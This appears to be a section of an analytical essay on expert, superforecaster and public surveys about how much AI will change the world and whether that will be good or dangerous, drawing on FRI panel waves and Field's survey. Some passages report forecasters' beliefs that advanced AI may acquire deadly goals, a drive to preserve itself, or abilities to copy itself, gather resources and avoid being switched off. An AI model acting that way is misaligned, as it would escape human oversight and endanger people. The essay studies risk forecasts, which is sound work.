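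The sceptics and the worried forecasters disagreed about both how much AI will change the world this century and how dangerous it will be. Their views over the next thousand years were fairly close on both questions. Much of their disagreement was about how fast the change would come. Neither period provides clean evidence that the two kinds of view are separate, because in neither did the groups agree about the amount of change but disagree about the danger.

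The two groups' forecasts over a thousand years also agree partly because the list combines very different disasters. The sceptics gave a 4 percent chance to a large fall in well-being by 2100 from people misusing AI, higher than the worried group's 2 percent. But they gave only a 0.02 percent chance to AI deliberately wiping out humanity by then, compared with the worried group's 12 percent. The medians for the three kinds of extinction on the list add up to about 0.06 percent for the sceptics, less than a hundredth of their 7.6 percent for all bad outcomes before 2100. For the worried group they add up to 15.5 percent, nearly half of their 35 percent. The sceptics were still concerned about AI, but they expected the harm to be smaller and people to survive it.

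### When forecasters had to assume a bigger change

The collaboration also produced conditional forecasts that assume different amounts of change, which are much rarer than comparisons of two groups. Participants estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if some event happens, and Rosenberg and colleagues worked out the chance this implied if it doesn't. Several of the events concern how far or how fast AI develops.

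| Event | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not | Worried group, if it happens | Worried group, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World economy grows over 15% in a year by 2070 | 0.50% | 0.10% | 26% | 19.75% |
| AI needs 100 times less computing power within a month, by 2030 | 0.30% | 0.10% | 32% | 23.06% |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months, by 2030 | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% | 21.75% |
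| Company investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level, by 2030 | 0.05% | 0.11% | 10% | 25.79% |

In both groups, the median estimate of the danger is higher when AI speeds up and lower when it slows down. This counts against psychological separability, since the same people changed their view of the danger when they assumed a different amount of change. But the change itself may not have worried them, because a worldwide pause would also be evidence that governments can cooperate, which would be good news even if nobody minded fast progress. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on each of these questions, except the one about growth.

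Participants disagreed more about the effect of explosive growth than the medians suggest. Of the 22, ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Six of the eleven people in the worried group lowered their estimates of the risk when they assumed explosive growth, although the group's median rose. One of them reasoned that if the economy could grow that fast, somebody must have found a way to control very capable AI. Others took such growth as a sign that dangerous AI had arrived.

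The median member of the worried group would have learned more about the danger from the answer to this question than from any other the group considered. But the answer would have changed people's views in opposite directions, so a survey could easily miss the link, as in the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary people.

In the same figures, when both groups assume explosive growth, the sceptics' median is 0.5 percent and the worried group's is 26 percent, so the gap is still about 25 percentage points. Mowshowitz's idea is that most people who seem relaxed about AI just expect less of it, like Ann in the earlier example. If all the sceptics were like her, the two medians should be much closer under that assumption.

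That suggests the groups disagree about danger as well as speed, but the test isn't quite fair, because they may have pictured different kinds of AI behind the same economic growth. One worried participant wrote that growth over 15 percent would mean superintelligence had almost certainly arrived. A sceptic could imagine the same growth coming from AI that does as people tell it. A better test would have asked both groups how likely catastrophe is if AI displaces humans as the main force on Earth by, say, 2060.

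### The questions that explained the gap, and the ones that didn't

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's minds. The best one for bringing the groups' views closer together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

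Even this question would close only about 5 percent of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael. Blake put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael put it at 22.9 percent. If the testers found those abilities, Blake would go up to 0.22 percent and Yael to 30.5 percent, which would widen the gap. If they didn't, Blake would hardly move and Yael would drop to 19.4 percent. The second result is more likely in their combined view, so on average the gap shrinks by about one percentage point, mostly because Yael becomes less worried.

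Mathematically, the sceptics couldn't expect their estimates to move far. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that she will later put it at 1 percent or above, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already averages out to 0.1 percent. Her estimate could still rise sharply, but she can't consistently think that likely.

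Several popular topics made no difference to the median person in either group. One was whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4 percent a year until 2030. Many participants thought such growth wouldn't be very unusual, or couldn't see what it had to do with extinction. Another was whether AI would write popular phone apps and review articles for respectable journals without human help.

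For both groups, the most informative question due to be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would lower its estimate to 6 percent if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved theirs. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. Relying on such people is reasonable if you trust their judgment, but it also means that each group's views can stay the same until its own experts change their minds.

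The deeper disagreements were partly about AI's goals. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, the worried group thought a very capable AI would probably end up with goals that are deadly for people. The sceptics thought such goals were possible but saw no reason to think them more likely than thousands of harmless ones. Gus, one of the sceptics, put the chance that such an AI would seek human extinction at 15 percent, and suspected that other sceptics would find this high. People could disagree about this even if they agreed completely about how powerful AI will be.

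Other arguments tied the danger directly to the size of the change. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and so doubted that humanity could die out within 77 years. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. A sceptic who reasons this way doubts extinction partly because they expect slow change, so becoming less sure that change will be slow ought to weaken that doubt.

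### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for similar clusters of beliefs in a larger group. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, and 111 AI researchers, engineers and safety specialists rated their agreement with nine statements about AI.

Field found two clusters of views and named them "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch off a badly behaved AI and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who thought advanced AIs would develop a drive to preserve themselves tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

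Respondents don't fit neatly into the two clusters. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want people to work on it.

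Almost all of the linked beliefs are about danger and control. None of the nine statements is about how much AI will change the world, so the clusters can't show that views on this go together with views on how good AI will be. The answers about dates can't show it either, because Field asked when people *wanted* AGI, not when they expected it. People in the tool cluster tended to want it sooner. But Field defined AGI as AI that does science better than the best human scientists, and anyone who wants that soon may well expect enormous changes and look forward to them.

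The statement that comes closest is "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42 percent agreed with. But it combines a forecast with an attitude. Someone who expects AGI in ten years and thinks it will be harmless would disagree that it is far away but might agree that it isn't worth worrying about.

Safety researchers stood out on both subjects. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 3.57 for the statement that existing methods can produce AGI, compared with 2.40 for academics, and 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27. These differences suggest a link between expecting powerful AI and fearing it, but the safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people, since all nine are exact multiples of one-seventh, and most of the safety researchers in the survey came through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

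Field suggests that some sceptics are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature, but the correlation is weak. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all pursue things like resources and survival, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. FRI's sceptics also count against this explanation, because their forecast was still 0.12 percent after they had read a series of essays on AI risk, questioned specialists and argued for weeks.

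In a small experiment, Field also gave each participant one of four texts at random. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, vividly describes very fast AI progress. If it had made readers expect more from AI, researchers could have checked whether those readers' fears changed too. But opinions hardly changed whichever text people read, and only 87 people got past that part of the survey, or about 22 per text.

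### What happens when researchers choose people by their opinions

FRI chose its sceptics because they had given extinction less than a 1 percent chance in the 2022 tournament. It chose the worried group because it expected them to give existential catastrophe more than a 10 percent chance. It found them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and from the wider effective altruism community. Choosing people who disagreed made sense for a debate, but the median AI expert from the tournament, who gave 3 percent, wouldn't have fitted in either group.

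Choosing people this way makes an existing correlation look stronger, because it leaves out the people between the extremes, whose answers would have weakened it. Suppose that how much change people expect and how afraid they are both follow a bell curve, and that the correlation between them is 0.25 in the whole population. If researchers recruit only the most afraid tenth and the least afraid tenth, the correlation in their sample will be about 0.42.

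It can also create a correlation where none exists. Suppose there are 400 forecasters, with 100 in each combination of worried or calm and expecting large or small change, so that the two views are independent. An organiser wants ten worried people who can present the usual case for AI risk. That case begins with AI becoming extremely powerful, so all ten expect large change. She then picks ten calm people at random, and five of them expect large change. In her sample, ten of the fifteen people who expect large change are worried and none of the five who expect small change are, even though the two views are unrelated among the 400.

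Something similar may have happened in the collaboration. FRI wanted people who could explain the worried view clearly, which probably ruled out anyone like Bender, who expects AI to do great harm without being very capable. Its sceptics were mostly superforecasters, who may be cautious about any dramatic forecast, good or bad. People like Amodei, who expect both enormous benefits and serious risk, could have joined the worried group, but enthusiasts who expect enormous benefits and almost no risk had no obvious place. So the complete separation of the two groups on economic growth is weak evidence of how closely the two views go together among people in general. The conditional answers are less affected, because they compare each person with herself.

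Recruiting people from only one end of the range of views, by contrast, tends to hide a correlation. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey about both subjects. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, compared with 10 percent among the AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey. The median respondent put the chance of AGI by 2033 at 50 percent, with AGI defined as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

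People at the summit who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation was only −0.25, so you can infer very little about how afraid someone is from their date. A link this weak would support treating the two views as separate, but it could be a good deal stronger among people at large, many of whom expect AGI next century or never. The organisers had mostly invited people who already worried about AI, and everyone who answered gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2045. Surveying such a narrow group can weaken a correlation. In the bell-curve example, a correlation of 0.25 in the whole population drops to about 0.11 if researchers survey only the most afraid tenth.

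## A forecasting panel asked about both size and sign

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which had run the debate between sceptics and worried forecasters, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a much larger project that doesn't pick people for their opinions. About once a month, FRI sends panel members five or six questions about the future of AI, and it plans to continue for at least three years (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

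In the eighth survey (Wave 8), FRI asked the same people how much AI will change human society and whether its effect on the United States will be good or bad.

### Who is on the panel

In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, mostly at think tanks. FRI found the academics mainly through citations and conferences, company staff through the teams behind leading models, and policy researchers through think tanks' staff pages. It also asked people to recommend two experts they would probably agree with and two they would probably disagree with.

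Some kinds of experts were more likely to take part than others. Of those who answered the first survey, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14 percent of the people FRI originally planned to invite. Only 8 percent worked at a top AI company, compared with 18 percent of the original list. FRI corrects for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and the main results hardly change. But this correction works only if the company researchers who answered think like the ones who didn't.

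The panel also has 60 superforecasters, whom FRI found through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of them. Most had finished in the top 2 percent in at least one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency.

The third group is about 1,400 members of the American public, mostly people who had put a lot of effort into earlier FRI studies. FRI weights their answers to match the country's mix of age, gender, race, income, education and political party. Even so, someone who will spend half an hour forecasting drug sales for $8 may not be typical of her age group and party. (Experts get about $167 per survey.)

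The public expects less from AI than the experts do. To test whether careless answers explain this gap, Murphy and colleagues compared the more accurate half of the public with the less accurate half, based on their answers to 24 earlier questions about things like temperatures and share prices. Neither half consistently predicted more AI progress than the other.

### What the scoring covers

FRI gives prizes for accuracy and uses scoring rules that reward honesty. For a yes-or-no event, it squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70 percent likely. If she says 70 percent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100 percent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse.

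This works well for questions such as what share of taxi-app trips will be in driverless cars in 2030. It works less well for AI's level on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale (TRS) in 2040, because no official statistic records it and forecasters would have to wait a long time for a prize. Where no hard data exist, FRI plans to ask the panelists for their best estimate on the resolution date and score the old forecasts against those estimates. A forecast of AI's importance in 2040 may therefore be partly a forecast of what panelists will think in 2040.

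The question about whether AI will be good for the country is even harder to score, since the answers are phrases like "somewhat positive". Murphy and colleagues had pointed out that a similar question from the pollster Pew has no measurable outcome, and had warned that people sometimes use surveys to express what they want instead of what they expect. A panelist who dislikes AI companies can say that AI will be bad for America without losing a prize.

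### How much change the panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists divided their probability among levels 5 to 10 of the TRS. These are the averages for the two specialist groups:

| AI's level in 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
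| 7 or below | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, like electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

(The first row is 100 minus the sum of the others.) In Wave 1, in the summer of 2025, the public gave AI a 43 percent chance of reaching level 8 or higher, while experts gave it 63 percent.

Among people who answered both waves, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average hardly changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters started about a third of a level below the experts, and that gap halved in nine months. If each level is ten times as powerful as the one below, the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 levels means about two and a half times the effect.

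These averages also don't show how much individual forecasts moved. Fifteen percent of participants raised theirs by more than a whole level, and 11 percent lowered theirs by that much. The experts also converged somewhat, with the share who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rising from 38 to 53 percent.

The experts' average level is about 8, and they think AI will most likely matter roughly as much as electricity, but their forecasts imply a much larger effect on average. If a level 8 technology has an effect of 1, a 9 has an effect of 10 and a 10 has an effect of 100. Level 10 then adds 0.11 × 100 = 11 to the experts' expected effect, level 9 adds 2.4, and everything lower adds less than 0.4. The total is nearly 14, and about four fifths of it comes from level 10, which they give an 11 percent chance. Silver's scale isn't precise enough to take the 14 literally. Still, on these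 forecasts, whether AI's expected effect is good or bad depends mostly on how good or bad level 10 would be.

### When "net impact" sounds like "net benefit"

FRI asked for the probability of different levels of "net impact on human society", but the word "net" makes this question about size ambiguous. Suppose a panelist expects AI to cure most cancers and also to put half the population out of work. She might call that an enormous impact, or she might subtract the harm from the good and call it a small one. If enough panelists subtract, the answers will understate how much change the panel expects.

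FRI's short description of level 10 is better. It refers to an event that alters the fate of the planet, and its example is the rise of humans, while Silver uses the more alarming example of AI taking control.

Panelists' written explanations show that some of them considered how good AI's effects would be when they answered the question about size. One expert who expected a low level wrote, "The average citizen will not have much benefit to buy from AI," and doubted that AI would deliver what people want, such as better and cheaper healthcare. These doubts are a reason to expect little good from AI, but they don't show that it will change little.

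Other explanations were only about size. One panelist thought AI would reach a high level because it would start improving itself, and that people are bad at imagining exponential growth. Another thought level 10 was unlikely because natural growth, like that of bacteria, eventually slows down. A third wrote that AI could replace human labour in most fields and force societies to adopt a new economic model, which could be wonderful or dreadful. Murphy and colleagues quote only a few of the explanations for the TRS forecasts, so it's hard to know how common each kind of reasoning is.

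### Good at problems, bad for friendships

In Wave 8, 57.5 percent of experts, 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42.0 percent of the public thought AI would have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The other 58 percent of the public includes anyone who expects good and bad to balance, so we can't conclude that most of the public expects harm. Combining "somewhat" and "very" also hides the difference between people who expect a small benefit and people who expect a large one.

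FRI also asked whether AI will make people better or worse at several things that matter in life:

| Share of each group | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

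Among experts, 58.3 percent expected people to get better at making difficult decisions. The public was split, with 36.9 percent expecting people to get better and 39 percent expecting them to get worse.

If the same experts answered all the questions, at least 41 percent must expect people to get better at solving problems and worse at forming relationships, because the two shares, 72.7 and 68.4 percent, add up to 41 points more than 100. By the same arithmetic, at least 26 percent must think that AI will be good for the country overall but bad for relationships. So many experts expect AI to be good for some parts of life and bad for others, and their overall judgment depends on how much they care about each part.

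The public and the experts are about 24 points apart on problem-solving but less than two points apart on relationships, where the experts are gloomier. This also counts against the idea that the public just feels worse about AI in general, because we would then expect it to be gloomier than the experts about everything.

Experts worry about AI's effect on relationships, and they seem to expect that effect to be large. In an earlier wave, the median expert predicted that 15 percent of American adults would use AI for companionship daily by 2030 and 30 percent by 2040, up from 6 percent in 2025. The same panel expects AI to make great progress in mathematics, which few people would consider bad. So experts can expect large changes in two areas and think one is good and the other bad.

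People who agree that AI will bring benefits may still not expect anyone to feel better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10 of its forecasting panel, from June and July 2026. In 2025, people around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average. Most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 to 5.6, regardless of how fast the institute told panelists to assume AI would progress. Some panelists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor COVID-19 had changed the average much. These ratings may be a poor measure of whether life is getting better, or people may get used to changes in their lives.

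Wave 10 also included a question about how much money American chatbot users would want, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median expert said about $450 for 2026. This is weaker evidence that AI is doing people good than it may seem, because the students in Acemoglu's TikTok example also wanted money to quit an app they would have preferred nobody to use.

### Less change but more hope

Superforecasters expect slightly less change from AI than experts do, but are more likely to think the effect will be positive. The public expects the least change and is the least likely to think the effect will be positive.

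FRI uses "optimistic" in two senses, which makes size and sign easy to confuse. When Murphy and colleagues write that superforecasters are "more optimistic" than experts about drug discovery, they mean that superforecasters expect AI-discovered drugs to have a larger share of sales. They also use "valence" for whether a forecast points to faster or slower progress. In the report on Wave 8, viewing AI "more optimistically" means expecting it to do good. Superforecasters usually expect less progress than experts do, but they are more optimistic that AI will do good.

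Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same forecasts on the TRS, which makes the comparison between them more interesting. They come close to being two groups who agree about how much AI will change but disagree about whether this will be good, which the debate between sceptics and worried forecasters lacked. This suggests that a group's view of the size doesn't determine its view of the sign.

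But the evidence for a difference in sign is weak. FRI doesn't weight the superforecasters' answers, and 69.8 and 50.9 percent match 37 and 27 people out of 53. If about 53 superforecasters and 200 experts answered, the 12-point gap in how many expect a positive effect has a standard error of about 7 points. If the two groups had the same views, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in eleven. The 17.5-point gap on relationships is more convincing.

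The public differs from the other two groups more clearly, but it also differs from them in many ways besides its views on AI. People who think AI is important and good are more likely to make a career of it, and that alone would make experts score higher than the public on both questions. If this were the whole explanation, we would expect staff at AI companies to predict more progress than economists do. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences of this kind between the four types of expert, although their groups were small and they compared forecasts of progress, not views on whether AI will be good.

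The American public's forecasts aren't uniformly lower either. In Wave 1 the public gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 26 percent chance, slightly more than the experts' 23 percent, but expected AI to have a smaller effect on society by 2040. The public may doubt that capable AI will change much, or may have understood "rapid" to mean something less dramatic than the experts did.

### Each person's pair of answers

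Even large and reliable differences between the groups wouldn't show whether the two views are linked within each group. Suppose 100 experts and 100 members of the public answer both questions, with results close to the real ones for sign:

| Group and expected change | People | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who expect large change | 70 | 35 (50%) |
| Experts who expect small change | 30 | 23 (77%) |
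| Public who expect large change | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| Public who expect small change | 60 | 32 (53%) |

In this table, 58 percent of the experts and 42 percent of the public are positive. The experts also expect more change, so the group averages suggest that people who expect more change are more hopeful. But within each group, the people who expect large change are much less hopeful. You could also fill in the table so that they are more hopeful without changing either group's totals.

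The two questions also cover different places and periods. The TRS question is about human society in 2040, while the question about good and bad is about the United States over a period that runs to 2046. A panelist might think AI will be good for America, where most of the leading companies are, and bad for countries that lose their factories and call centres. She might also expect a rough first decade and a better second one. If her answers on size and sign seem unrelated, it could be because she was thinking about different places and dates.

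FRI could still learn a lot by comparing each panelist's expected TRS level with their answer about AI's overall effect. With about 200 experts, even a correlation of 0.14 would be statistically significant. FRI should also check whether "very positive" and "very negative" are both more common answers among people who expect a 9 or a 10 than among everyone else, since that pattern might not show up in a correlation.

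The report on Wave 8 gives only group figures, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has compared each panelist's own answers on other questions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) divides each panelist's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same person's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. When FRI launched the panel, it also said it planned to look for "schools of thought", meaning groups of people who give similar answers across many questions. If one school expects large change and great benefits while another expects equally large change and great harm, that would be much better evidence of separate views on size and sign than the three averages are.

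Asking panelists again whether AI's overall effect will be good or bad would also help. FRI already knows which of them raised their TRS forecasts between 2025 and 2026, so it could see whether people who come to expect more change also become more hopeful or more afraid. This wouldn't prove that one view caused the other, since the same news could affect both, but it would avoid the problem of comparing groups as different as experts, superforecasters and the public.

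A single answer about AI's overall effect still doesn't show which future a panelist has in mind. She may say "somewhat positive" because she is picturing a level 8, which she thinks is most likely, even if she thinks a level 10 would be a disaster. FRI could find out by asking about each level separately, as Silver did in his chart.

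## The same panel's forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) came close to doing this in its next two surveys. It asked the panel to forecast what would happen if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and what would happen if it progressed rapidly. Wave 9, in May and June 2026, covered harms, and Wave 10, in June and July, covered benefits. Panelists who expect more capable AI to do both more harm and more good could say so, which a single question about AI's overall effect doesn't allow.

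### Three versions of 2030

Murphy and colleagues describe three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can review the research on a topic as well as a good PhD student, but it rarely solves hard problems itself. It can do about half the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help.

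In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days, replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff and drive a taxi anywhere a person can. Automated laboratories make rapid but incremental advances in things like solar cells.

In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best human minds. It finishes years of research in days, weeks or months. One AI can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, turn it into a film and negotiate the contracts for both. Robots can fix the plumbing and do the dishes at the same time.

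All of this is about what AI can do reliably, at a cost no higher than a professional's earnings for the same time, and not about how widely people use it. AI could therefore progress rapidly even if governments kept the best systems from the public. That is plausible, since the median expert in Wave 9 gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

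The scenarios differ in how capable AI is, which only partly determines how much it changes the world. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same three scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they had different beliefs about the pace of progress. Two economists who both assume that AI will beat people at most tasks by 2030 can still expect very different amounts of change.

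The rapid scenario also leans somewhat toward the good. It mentions custom-made cancer cures and cars that are 99.9 percent safer than human drivers, but no new weapons and no AI that disobeys. In it, people still set the "high-level vision", so someone who takes it literally will assume that humans are in charge at the end of 2030. That might make her less worried than if FRI had told her only that AI would surpass people at nearly everything.

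### A forecast of votes

FRI asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 28 percent for slow progress and 23 percent for rapid progress. These figures are forecasts of a vote, but Murphy and colleagues first reported them as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, illustrated the problem with a hypothetical poll about a volcano. Suppose a pollster asks what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. By then they will all know whether it has, so the share will be close to 0 or 100 percent. Two people who put the chance of an eruption at 49 and 51 percent could therefore reasonably answer 0 and 100.

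AI progress is less clear-cut than an eruption, so the votes will be more divided, but the vote share a panelist expects can still differ from her own probability. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance. She expects 80 percent of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 15 percent if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 15 = 21.5 percent, more than twice her own probability.

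After this criticism, FRI changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The public's 26 percent is also a forecast of votes, so it doesn't show that the public thinks rapid progress is more likely than the experts do. One of the report's authors defended the question by saying that FRI can reward accurate forecasts of a vote. That is a decent reason to ask it, but FRI could also have asked panelists for their own views.

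Bouchard's first complaint was that the slow scenario was already close to AGI. Panelists had no option in which AI hardly improves, and seeing so much progress labelled "slow" might have led them to expect more. The report's author replied that panelists only had to pick the closest scenario, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Whoever is right, the forecasts compare a fairly large change with an enormous one and don't cover a world in which AI changes very little.

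Karger and colleagues avoided the voting problem by asking people directly for probabilities. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4 percent chance, which leaves 38.6 percent for slow progress. The 38.6 percent is higher than the 28 percent in FRI's panel, but the two studies asked different people different questions.

The panelists had to assume rapid progress when they forecast its harms and benefits, so those forecasts don't depend much on how likely they thought it was.

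### More danger and better health

These are some of the median expert's forecasts from the two waves:

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
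| American life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

FRI counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Both hopeful and gloomy panelists thought faster progress made a catastrophe more likely, because it leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would make governments act before a catastrophe happened.

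FRI also asked about catastrophes of this size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance at 15 percent by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI, which leaves about 5 points for other causes. Under slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30 percent of the risk to AI. If the 2 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is 30 percent of the total, the total is nearly 7 percent, and other causes again account for about 5 points. This comparison is rough because it mixes medians from different questions, but it gives little support to Hoffman and Beato's hope that AI will make nuclear war and pandemics less likely.

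The panel expected Americans' reported cybercrime losses to more than double from nearly $21 billion in 2025, even with slow AI progress. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion in 2031. Many panelists expected deepfakes and messages tailored to each victim to increase fraud.

The panel also thought rapid progress could threaten democracy. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian by the Economist Intelligence Unit's ratings. When FRI didn't specify how fast AI would progress, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian. But an expert who expects no change could still see a considerable chance of two more, so these figures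 don't show how much of the danger comes from faster AI.

Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply that these deaths would fall by 34 percent under slow progress and 80 percent under rapid progress. Many panelists doubted that new drugs would make much difference soon, because poverty and bad health systems keep these diseases deadly. Some thought AI might help by making poor regions richer. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths under rapid progress than under slow progress, but by a smaller margin.

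American life expectancy is now about 79, after rising by 13 years between 1946 and 2023. An extra decade would be comparable to most of the gain since 1950. Many panelists expected the rich to get more of those extra years than the poor.

The median expert also expected rapid progress to raise annual growth in advanced economies to 5 percent in 2050, from about 2 percent over the past two decades. In developing countries, growth would be close to 6 percent, about the same as in the 2000s and somewhat higher than the 4.4 percent of 2025. Some panelists thought AI and robots would bring factories back to rich countries, and people in poor countries could then no longer move from low-paid work into manufacturing.

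Capable AI may be easier to misuse than to use well. A criminal needs only a computer and a victim, while delivering a malaria treatment takes clinics, nurses and funding. If rules or poverty keep AI's abilities from spreading, the benefits could shrink more than the harms. But good rules could reduce the harms more than the benefits by keeping dangerous systems away from criminals while letting hospitals use them.

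Karger and colleagues found that economists expected a similar mix of gains and losses in the American economy under rapid AI progress. The economists forecast annual growth of 3.5 percent by 2050, but they also expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62 to 55 percent and the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth. Whether fewer people working is bad depends partly on why they stopped, since some may be happy to retire early if they can afford it.

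Economists gave fairly similar forecasts when they weren't assuming any scenario, but the range of plausible outcomes was much wider under rapid progress. That fits the triangle of possible outcomes, which widens as the amount of change grows.

### The most hopeful group expects more accidents

In Wave 9, panelists also forecast smaller disasters, in a question that didn't specify how fast AI would progress. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, and the median member of the public said 35 percent. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

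In the Forecasting Research Institute's previous wave, superforecasters were the most likely to expect AI to be good for the United States, and the public was the least likely. Superforecasters also give the highest probability of a serious accident, and the public gives the lowest.

That makes more sense if many people expect AI to do rather little than if the public simply fears AI more than everyone else. People who expect little from AI would be less likely to predict either a large benefit or a large accident. They might also have trouble imagining how a chatbot could damage a power grid.

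### Longer lives, but not happier ones

Life satisfaction is the exception to this pattern, as the panel expects it to stay almost flat at any speed of progress. No group's median forecast goes above 6.1 out of 10 in any scenario, compared with 5.44 in 2025. Some panelists thought most people wouldn't share in the new wealth, or that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose".

Of the questions in the two waves, this is the closest to one about whether AI will be good overall, because health, money, jobs and loneliness can all affect the answer. Panelists give almost the same forecast under faster progress. They may think the gains and losses will roughly cancel out, or that nothing changes this number much.

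The rating's design somewhat supports the second explanation. People place their lives on a ladder whose top step is the best possible life for them. If AI made it normal to live to 95 in good health, people might also raise their idea of the best possible life and choose the same step as before.

The main forecasts of life satisfaction are for 2040, while the figures for disease are for 2050 and the extra decade of life is for 2100. Most of those gains would therefore come too late to affect life satisfaction in 2040.

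A median forecast also leaves out unlikely disasters. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance and otherwise expects life to go on as usual will still put her median near today's level. Even if the catastrophe happened, the average would cover only survivors, so the deaths themselves wouldn't lower it.

### Sixty-four million against fifty-eight million

A rough calculation can put the extra danger and the extra health on the same scale. Rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe would, by definition, kill more than a tenth of humanity, or at least 800 million people today. Eight percent of 800 million is 64 million extra expected deaths.

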